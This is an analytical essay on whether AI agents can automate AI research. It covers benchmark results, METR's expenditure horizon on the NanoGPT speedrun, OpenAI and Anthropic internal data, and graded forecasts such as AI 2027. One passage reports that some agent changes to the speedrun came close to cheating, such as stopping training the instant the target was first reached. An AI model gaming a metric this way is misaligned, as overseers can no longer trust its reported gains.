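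Medals are a noisy measure too. In *MLE-World*'s (2026) tests, a single run could change an agent's gold-medal rate by two points. One agent won twice as many golds as another (11.8% against 5.9%), although the second submitted valid solutions more often and ranked about ten percentile points higher on average. Differences of a few points on the leaderboard therefore mean little, but a rise from 17% to 61% is too large to be noise.

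Chan and colleagues caution that agents can use newer techniques than many of their human competitors could. A Kaggle competition also supplies the question, the data and the measure of success, which a researcher usually has to find or invent.

### Replicating papers

PaperBench removes some of that help by giving the agent only a paper and some clarifications from its authors. The agent has to write all the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' own, and produce a script that regenerates the results. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. With help from each paper's authors, Starace and colleagues broke its replication into a tree of requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. The smallest requirements are graded pass or fail, and each larger one gets the weighted average of the parts below it. If a paper has two contributions with weights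 3 and 1, and an agent earns 40% on the first and 80% on the second, its score is 50%.

Grading a paper by hand took tens of hours, so a language model does it. The best version of this grader reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The best agent on PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, scored 21.0% in April 2025 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the twelve hours allowed, which suggests they seldom attempted the large experiments.

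Those scores are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 has since reached 95% on CORE-Bench, but PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write the code itself instead of using the original. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent can choose the question, design the study or decide what the results mean, because the paper already provides all three.

### Why agents lead at small budgets

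According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), the agent in each of RE-Bench's seven tasks tries to reduce either a model's error or a program's running time. Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on problems of this kind.

METR and others compared people and agents under different time limits on RE-Bench and PaperBench. On both, agents scored higher under short limits, but people scored higher when there was more time. Part of the reason is that an agent can read the code and try the standard improvements while a person is still working out the instructions.

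But speed doesn't explain why agents fall behind later. If an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice should beat the person on a $2,000 budget. METR explains this with an apple-picking model. Suppose agents pick apples quickly but can reach only the low branches, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree. Agents lead at first, but once the low branches are bare, a second agent has nothing left to pick, while people keep going at much the same pace.

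Under the model, an agent's performance on a problem depends on how much work other agents have already done on it, but not on how much work people have done, because people are equally likely to pick any branch. An agent can therefore look weak in a test just because an earlier agent has worked on the same problem.

### The expenditure horizon

METR turned this pattern into a measure. An agent's expenditure horizon on an optimization problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the person is. If an agent gains A(*B*) percent after spending *B* dollars, and people need *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon *H* satisfies

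A(*H*) = *H* / *c*.

Unlike the time horizon, this measure uses the size of the improvement instead of a pass or fail, and it includes the cost of experiments. It is defined only if agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR notes that if agents stayed ahead of people at every budget across frontier AI research, that would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight graphics processors as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each record.

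METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Because run times vary by chance, it re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvements, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

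| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing an agent's horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's gain when people caught up. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 had gained 1.4% by then, nearly everything it would ever find, compared with 0.12% if it costs them $1,000. The agents' inefficiency matters most when human labour is cheap, because 70 to 90% of their spending went on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. METR left computing costs out of the human figure because contributors said these were small.

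The human cost could also be higher than $2,500, because the estimate leaves out the published research that contributors drew on and the time they spent discussing ideas. But even a $14,400 horizon is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the whole speedrun. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun's progress, while people working with agents may have done much better.

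The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge into the project. These ideas account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help little on other models. A few changes came close to cheating, such as stopping training the moment the model first reached the target.

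The Decoder's article on the new measure points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the horizons describe models from before the summer of 2026. The horizons also don't show that agents are expensive in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. On the apple-picking model, agents can be very cheap for work within their reach but poor value for work beyond it.

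### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's figures look far more dramatic. Its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* describes a task in which a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's speed-up rose from about 3× to about 52× within a year.

A 17-fold rise is strong evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of engineering, but the size of a speed-up depends greatly on the starting code. On the NanoGPT speedrun, each 1% improvement cost people about $200 of work at first, when they were mostly importing known techniques, and about $2,500 later. Code that nobody has optimized may offer many easy gains, whereas engineers at a leading AI company have already made most of them in their own code. The 52-fold speed-up and Opus 4.8's 1.5% are therefore compatible, and the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what an agent alone can add to heavily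 optimized code.

### Engineers without new ideas

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines both how seven models work and how well they score. The models attempted 36 optimization tasks of two to twelve hours, three times each. Every task came with a working but deliberately poor starting program and an expert's solution. The researchers used the logs to score how quickly the agent found a good direction, how reliably its changes ran correctly, and how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks.

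Execution scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, while scores for finding a direction ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. The gap is hard to interpret because a change earns execution credit just by working, but a direction scores high only if it leads early to a result close to the expert's. The novelty review is more informative. Of 252 solutions, the best from each model on each task, only three were judged to use a new approach. Language models did the judging, so the exact number is uncertain, but it is consistent with the speedrun maintainer's opinion.

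### Two open questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a fixed score. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. One was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each paper, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

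The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reported their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered that question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried to detect the change in data with a few signals, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signals existed. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

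A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold went wrong in a different way, using up the $3,000 budget in just over two days. The agent found real data to work with, but its paper was no better supported.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers were coauthors of the study who knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They also didn't give a human newcomer the same six days. The original authors had taken months, so a good doctoral student might also have failed to write a publishable paper in that time. But a lack of time doesn't explain why the agents gave up on good ideas within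 hours and left their budgets unspent.

### From scores to automation

The argument that these results point to imminent automation has four steps.

1. Agents now do machine-learning engineering about as well as skilled people, and are improving fast.
2. Engineering makes up most of the work of AI research.
3. The remaining work will soon yield to agents too, or won't hold up the rest.
4. Once agents do nearly all the work, AI research will go many times faster.

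Therefore the automation of AI research, and a great acceleration, are close.

The evidence for the claim about engineering is good, at least for tasks with a clear goal, but nobody has good data on how much of AI research consists of such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions rather than on steadily improving a known metric. There is a small clue in the speedrun, whose contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One needed only ten minutes to implement a late idea that worked. If that is typical, writing the code is a modest part of the job even in a contest with a single number to improve.

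The main objection concerns the third step, since the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If part *i* takes a share *w*ᵢ of the time and agents make it *s*ᵢ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / Σ (*w*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ).

Suppose a project spends 10% of its time choosing the question, 15% designing experiments, 35% writing code, 25% running training and 15% interpreting results. These shares are invented, and they favour engineering.

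| What agents speed up | Whole project |
|---|---|
| Code, 3 times | 1.3 times |
| Code, 52 times | 1.5 times |
| Code, 52 times, and running training, 10 times | 2.3 times |
| The same, plus design and interpretation, 2 times | 3.5 times |
| Everything except choosing questions, without limit | 10 times |

Raising the speedup on coding from 3 times to 52 times makes the whole project only another 17% faster. Modest help with design and interpretation speeds it up much more, and those are the tasks where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test were weakest.

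The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They could instead choose projects that need a lot of code and little judgment, and gain more than the table's estimates. Computing power also limits the speedup, because a training run takes just as long when the researcher is an AI. If waiting for training takes 30% of a project's time, better research skill can't make the project more than 3.3 times faster unless agents find ways to run smaller experiments or more of them at once.

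The same arithmetic also gives those who expect a sudden change their best reply. If people must still do 10% of the work, the limit is 10 times. At 5% it is 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. Small gains at the end matter far more than large gains at the start, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence that a large one is far off. (Measured speed-ups inside AI companies bear on this more directly.)

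OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the newest public models as of July 2026 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. R&D World reports that METR concluded GPT-5.6 Sol does not enable fully automated AI research.

Whether AI systems can soon automate the remaining parts of research depends partly on whether anyone can build an automatic judge of research. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train models in the judgment the agents lacked. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Running the same reviewers on papers that experts admire would help show whether they can recognize good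 work.

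## How agents perform on real research inside AI companies

Premise 4 is that agents keep their ability in real conditions with little human help. AI companies are a favourable place to test this, because their researchers use the strongest agents and can spend heavily on them. If agents need constant help there, they will probably need at least as much elsewhere.

### What OpenAI counts as success

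In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates, from January to July, for tasks its researchers had given to agents. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

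Tasks in that record could count as successes even if people helped. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. On 18 November, OpenAI published an update on how often agents finished tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

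The next table estimates a rough time horizon by fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, placing each band at its geometric mean (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. But the difference in growth makes sense, because agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, which flattened the curve and barely changed the length of task they can do reliably.

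Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Agents did best at reading and reporting and worst at changing large systems that other people depend on. Task length may explain part of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

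TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

### Whether the tasks changed

OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better agents. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, and agents always succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If monitoring went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, total success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

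The real shift was probably smaller than that, but some of it was in this direction. Technical help and monitoring are the kinds of work at which agents succeed most, and OpenAI's September post reports that they grew especially fast between January and August, measured by how much text the agents produced.

The same post reports that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. Harder requests within the same length band would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by having its October agents redo a sample of the March tasks.

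The success rate also excludes work that researchers chose to do themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. An agent that succeeds at 46% of the three-hour tasks researchers give it would presumably succeed less often at the three-hour tasks they do themselves.

### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

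Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. The index can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, because Claude can lead a piece of work without finishing it correctly.

The February and August figures are also hard to extrapolate. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two figures reaches half of the research in early 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve through them, taking February as 1%, passes 90% as early as February 2027.

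### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, he estimates that METR's benchmark would imply horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

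Naam estimated those longer horizons, which nobody measured, from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so his estimates extend the rule beyond METR's measurements. If the scores were five points too high for predicting horizons, the gaps would halve.

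The two sides of the comparison may also measure human time differently. METR counts the time a skilled newcomer would need. OpenAI says only that its measure is the time a human would take, and an estimate based on a researcher who knows the code would be much shorter. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing by those factors would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33 times to between 2 and 7 times, and Google's from 41 times to between 2 and 8. Naam acknowledges this problem, which he says people had estimated at up to tenfold, and replies that his gaps are larger. That is true, but a tenfold correction would leave gaps of only about three or four times, which are a much weaker objection to the benchmark than a gap of 33.

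The scoring methods also differ, since programs score most of METR's tasks, while OpenAI uses an AI judge and leaves out the tasks the judge can't decide. Vague tasks are probably both the hardest to judge and the ones agents handle worst. If so, the published success rates are too high and Naam's gap is too small.

Real requests can also be impossible or ambiguous, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. This affects the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. On METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks of every length were impossible, that horizon would drop to about 8 minutes, and if more than a fifth were, the model couldn't reach 80% success at any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and he reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions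 much.

A comparison at 50% success depends less on such adjustments. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, while recent models have a horizon of a working week on METR's new suite, about 18 times as long. That gap is roughly half of Naam's gap for OpenAI. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain all of it or leave a gap of about 3.6 times.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening holds up better. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Under the five-point rule, that is a 3.8-fold increase in horizon over the seven months from March to October. On real tasks, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in that time and the 80% horizon about 1.3-fold, so the gap widened by a factor of about 1.4 at 50% success and 2.9 at 80%. Agents' autonomy on OpenAI's real work grew more slowly than the benchmarks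 implied, but it still doubled every five months at the 50% success rate, if the mix of tasks stayed the same.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

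The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, which covers only well-specified tasks, is that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

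The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

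OpenAI's equivalent figure is smaller still, at about 1.2. This is the ratio of its 16.4 points a year to the 14 in Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024. However, the two companies' ratios use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own slower pace in the past. OpenAI's baseline starts later and includes most of the same recent months, which makes any acceleration look smaller.

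Anthropic's baseline has the opposite problem. METR acknowledges that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam argues that much of the acceleration visible in public models was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. A company that is catching up improves faster than the leader, whatever tools it uses.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR stresses that this share is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

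METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they didn't determine how much AI contributed.

Employees' own estimates suggest much larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

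Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the company might be moving only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the rest.

OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that they think 60% of the team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, a productivity gain of about 1.7 times. The survey was small and the trade hypothetical, so this is weak evidence too, but the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal.

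### The argument over the redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders can check little beyond the AECI figures. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about parts of the conclusion.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

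One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. Others doubt METR's independence. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw.

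Supporters think the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. Zvi reads METR as implying that the AECI figures are only the part it is allowed to publish, and many people shortened their forecasts because of the assessment. That reading may be right, but accepting it means updating on evidence that readers can't see, some of which METR itself found ambiguous.

In one case, readers can compare what Anthropic published with what it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according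 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had a motive for caution, since its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold, but it was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look fast.

### Short horizons and faster progress

Agents that are reliable only on 16-minute tasks can still speed up research a lot, because people check their work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than from agents working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

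An agent that succeeds only about half the time can still save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking takes ten minutes. Including the time spent redoing failures by hand, the task takes the researcher 107 minutes on average instead of 180, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate and a 20-minute check, the speed-up is about 1.4 times. Both calculations assume that the check is always right and that the researcher has other work to do while the agent runs.

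Researchers usually have other work, because they run many agents at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October the agents of an average OpenAI researcher did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Running more agents can increase the total work without any single agent handling a longer task.

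METR's index and OpenAI's success rates also measure different things. AECI tracks how fast new models gain points on tasks that are easy to check, which METR gives as a reason its estimate may be too high. A company could double that pace by using agents to run more experiments, while people still chose the experiments and fixed the agents' mistakes. Even so, its agents might get only slightly better at the company's messier work.

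The findings don't conflict, because METR didn't attribute the acceleration to agents that work unaided for days. They also come from different companies, and Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length, so its agents could be more dependable than OpenAI's. OpenAI's records are more direct evidence on premise 4 because they measure how often agents finish real work without help. The acceleration at Anthropic mostly shows that agents are useful.

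People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are a few employees' recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend, but they are the only published account of whether agents have begun to contribute research ideas, which benchmarks don't test.

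## What each side predicted and what happened

Both camps have made forecasts since before 2025, and some have now come due. A forecast can be graded only if it names a quantity, a date and a way of deciding the result. Those who expect fast progress have published many more such forecasts than sceptics, so any list of errors will contain more of theirs. To balance this, the table also includes some claims that are hard to grade. It is current as of early December 2026.

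| Who and when | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024; AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Both happened in late 2022 | Too slow |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | AI's abilities remained very uneven | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, before 2025 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025 | None did | Missed |
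| METR, March 2025 | 50% horizon of a month around 2030 | About a working week in September 2026 | Too slow so far |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading company has $18 billion in annualized revenue in late 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion | Slightly low |
| Model behind *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of about three working weeks by end of 2026 | Even the 50% horizon was about one week in September | Too high |
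| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by end of 2026 | METR's estimates imply that AI raised Anthropic's overall pace about 1.7 times | Ahead, if METR is right |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Not yet | Open, loosely defined |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four of a set list of hard tasks by end of 2025 | Depends on who judges | Hard to grade |
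| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI's effects arrive through slow adoption | Code output rose far more than software releases | No date or number |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in September | Too low |
| Collaborators of Kirgis and Kapoor, 2026 | Agents doing research get stuck in errors they can't fix | The agents fixed them | Wrong |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI surpasses human AI researchers in 2027 | | Open |

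The verdicts on Musk and McLau come from *2025 in AI predictions*, which also marks as false the programmer Victor Taelin's forecast that by the end of 2025 his company would have an AI able to prove theorems as well as he can. Someone who looked only at these three forecasts would conclude that believers in fast progress are always wrong, while someone who looked only at METR, Cotra and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay would conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI. Neither list is good evidence, because the person compiling it could choose the forecasts after seeing the results.

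A fairer method scores every forecast a person made. The Brier score, for example, is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. McLau's 60% scores 0.36, a little worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. A single score says little about a forecaster, but an average over many says a lot. Zvi's *AI #194* adds that half of all events should happen later than a good forecaster's median date, so a quiet 2027 wouldn't discredit people who had only given an intelligence explosion a real chance that year. It would count against anyone who had been sure.

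### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts their medians at 2028 or later and describes the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning they saw about a one in five chance that progress would be even faster.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed. If the scenario had a quantity reaching some level in six months and it took twelve, progress ran at half the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it thinks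 shouldn't count so heavily. That is reasonable, but the grade depends a good deal on the weighting.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it rose by only two and a half points. But the benchmark's faulty tests made 85% almost impossible to reach.

The forecast's accuracy on time horizons depends on which version is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecast's April 2025 model. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published chart, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the faster curve, so they had reason to think progress fell short.

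The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the overall 65% relies heavily on benchmarks and data centres. A co-author of the scenario replied that the 17% mostly reflects a revised estimate of the size of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. The scenario was written before METR published its trial showing that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the AI Futures Project accepts that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. The reply is fair, but it also means the scenario started from a wrong value for the quantity that drives it.

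Other assessments were more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found the world about one month behind the scenario, though it called the predictions it checked the easiest to verify. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains why vague forecasts are more likely to come true than detailed ones. This applies to the scenario's qualitative predictions, most of which its authors judged to be on pace. For example, they correctly predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, but most sceptics would have said the same, so this doesn't favour either side. They were wrong on a more specific prediction, that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at two months or less.

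Progress is behind the scenario on one of its markers for the end of 2026 and ahead on another. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one working week in September is far behind the scenario's 80% horizon of three weeks in December. On the speed of research, the authors calculate that METR's estimate for Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

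The scenario's 1.9 applies to software research alone, while METR's estimate of 1.7 applies to all progress, including progress from more computing power. If software research supplied half of all progress, speeding it up 1.9 times would raise the overall pace only 1.45 times, less than METR's estimate. Either agents with fairly short horizons speed up research more than in the scenario, or METR's estimate is too high.

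### Forecasts that were too low

METR's 2025 paper projected that agents' time horizons would double about every seven months. Starting from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, that rate gives a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in September 2026. The reported horizon, a 40-hour working week, is 7.5 times as long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month (167 hours) around April 2027, nearly three years earlier than projected. If METR's estimates of task length were wrong by a factor of two, that date would move by only 3.6 months.

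Ajeya Cotra withdrew her forecast about a month after making it. On January 14, 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra gives that noisy estimate less weight than the model's results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She raised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by then, so her new guess looks closer than the old one.

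Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can split most projects that take a person-year. She suspects many such projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, and the time horizon would rise sharply. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. METR's forecast of month-long tasks may therefore come true without agents having the abilities people associate with a month of work.

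A coding forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, was also too low. The forecast was 14%, and the actual result was 33%.

Yet forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025. Respondents to one survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Those errors don't fit the usual sceptical account, in which test scores rise faster than commercial value. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* argues that the overestimate shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. It points out that two people can agree about future scores but disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, if one of them thinks the scores are a poor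 guide to it, and checking benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

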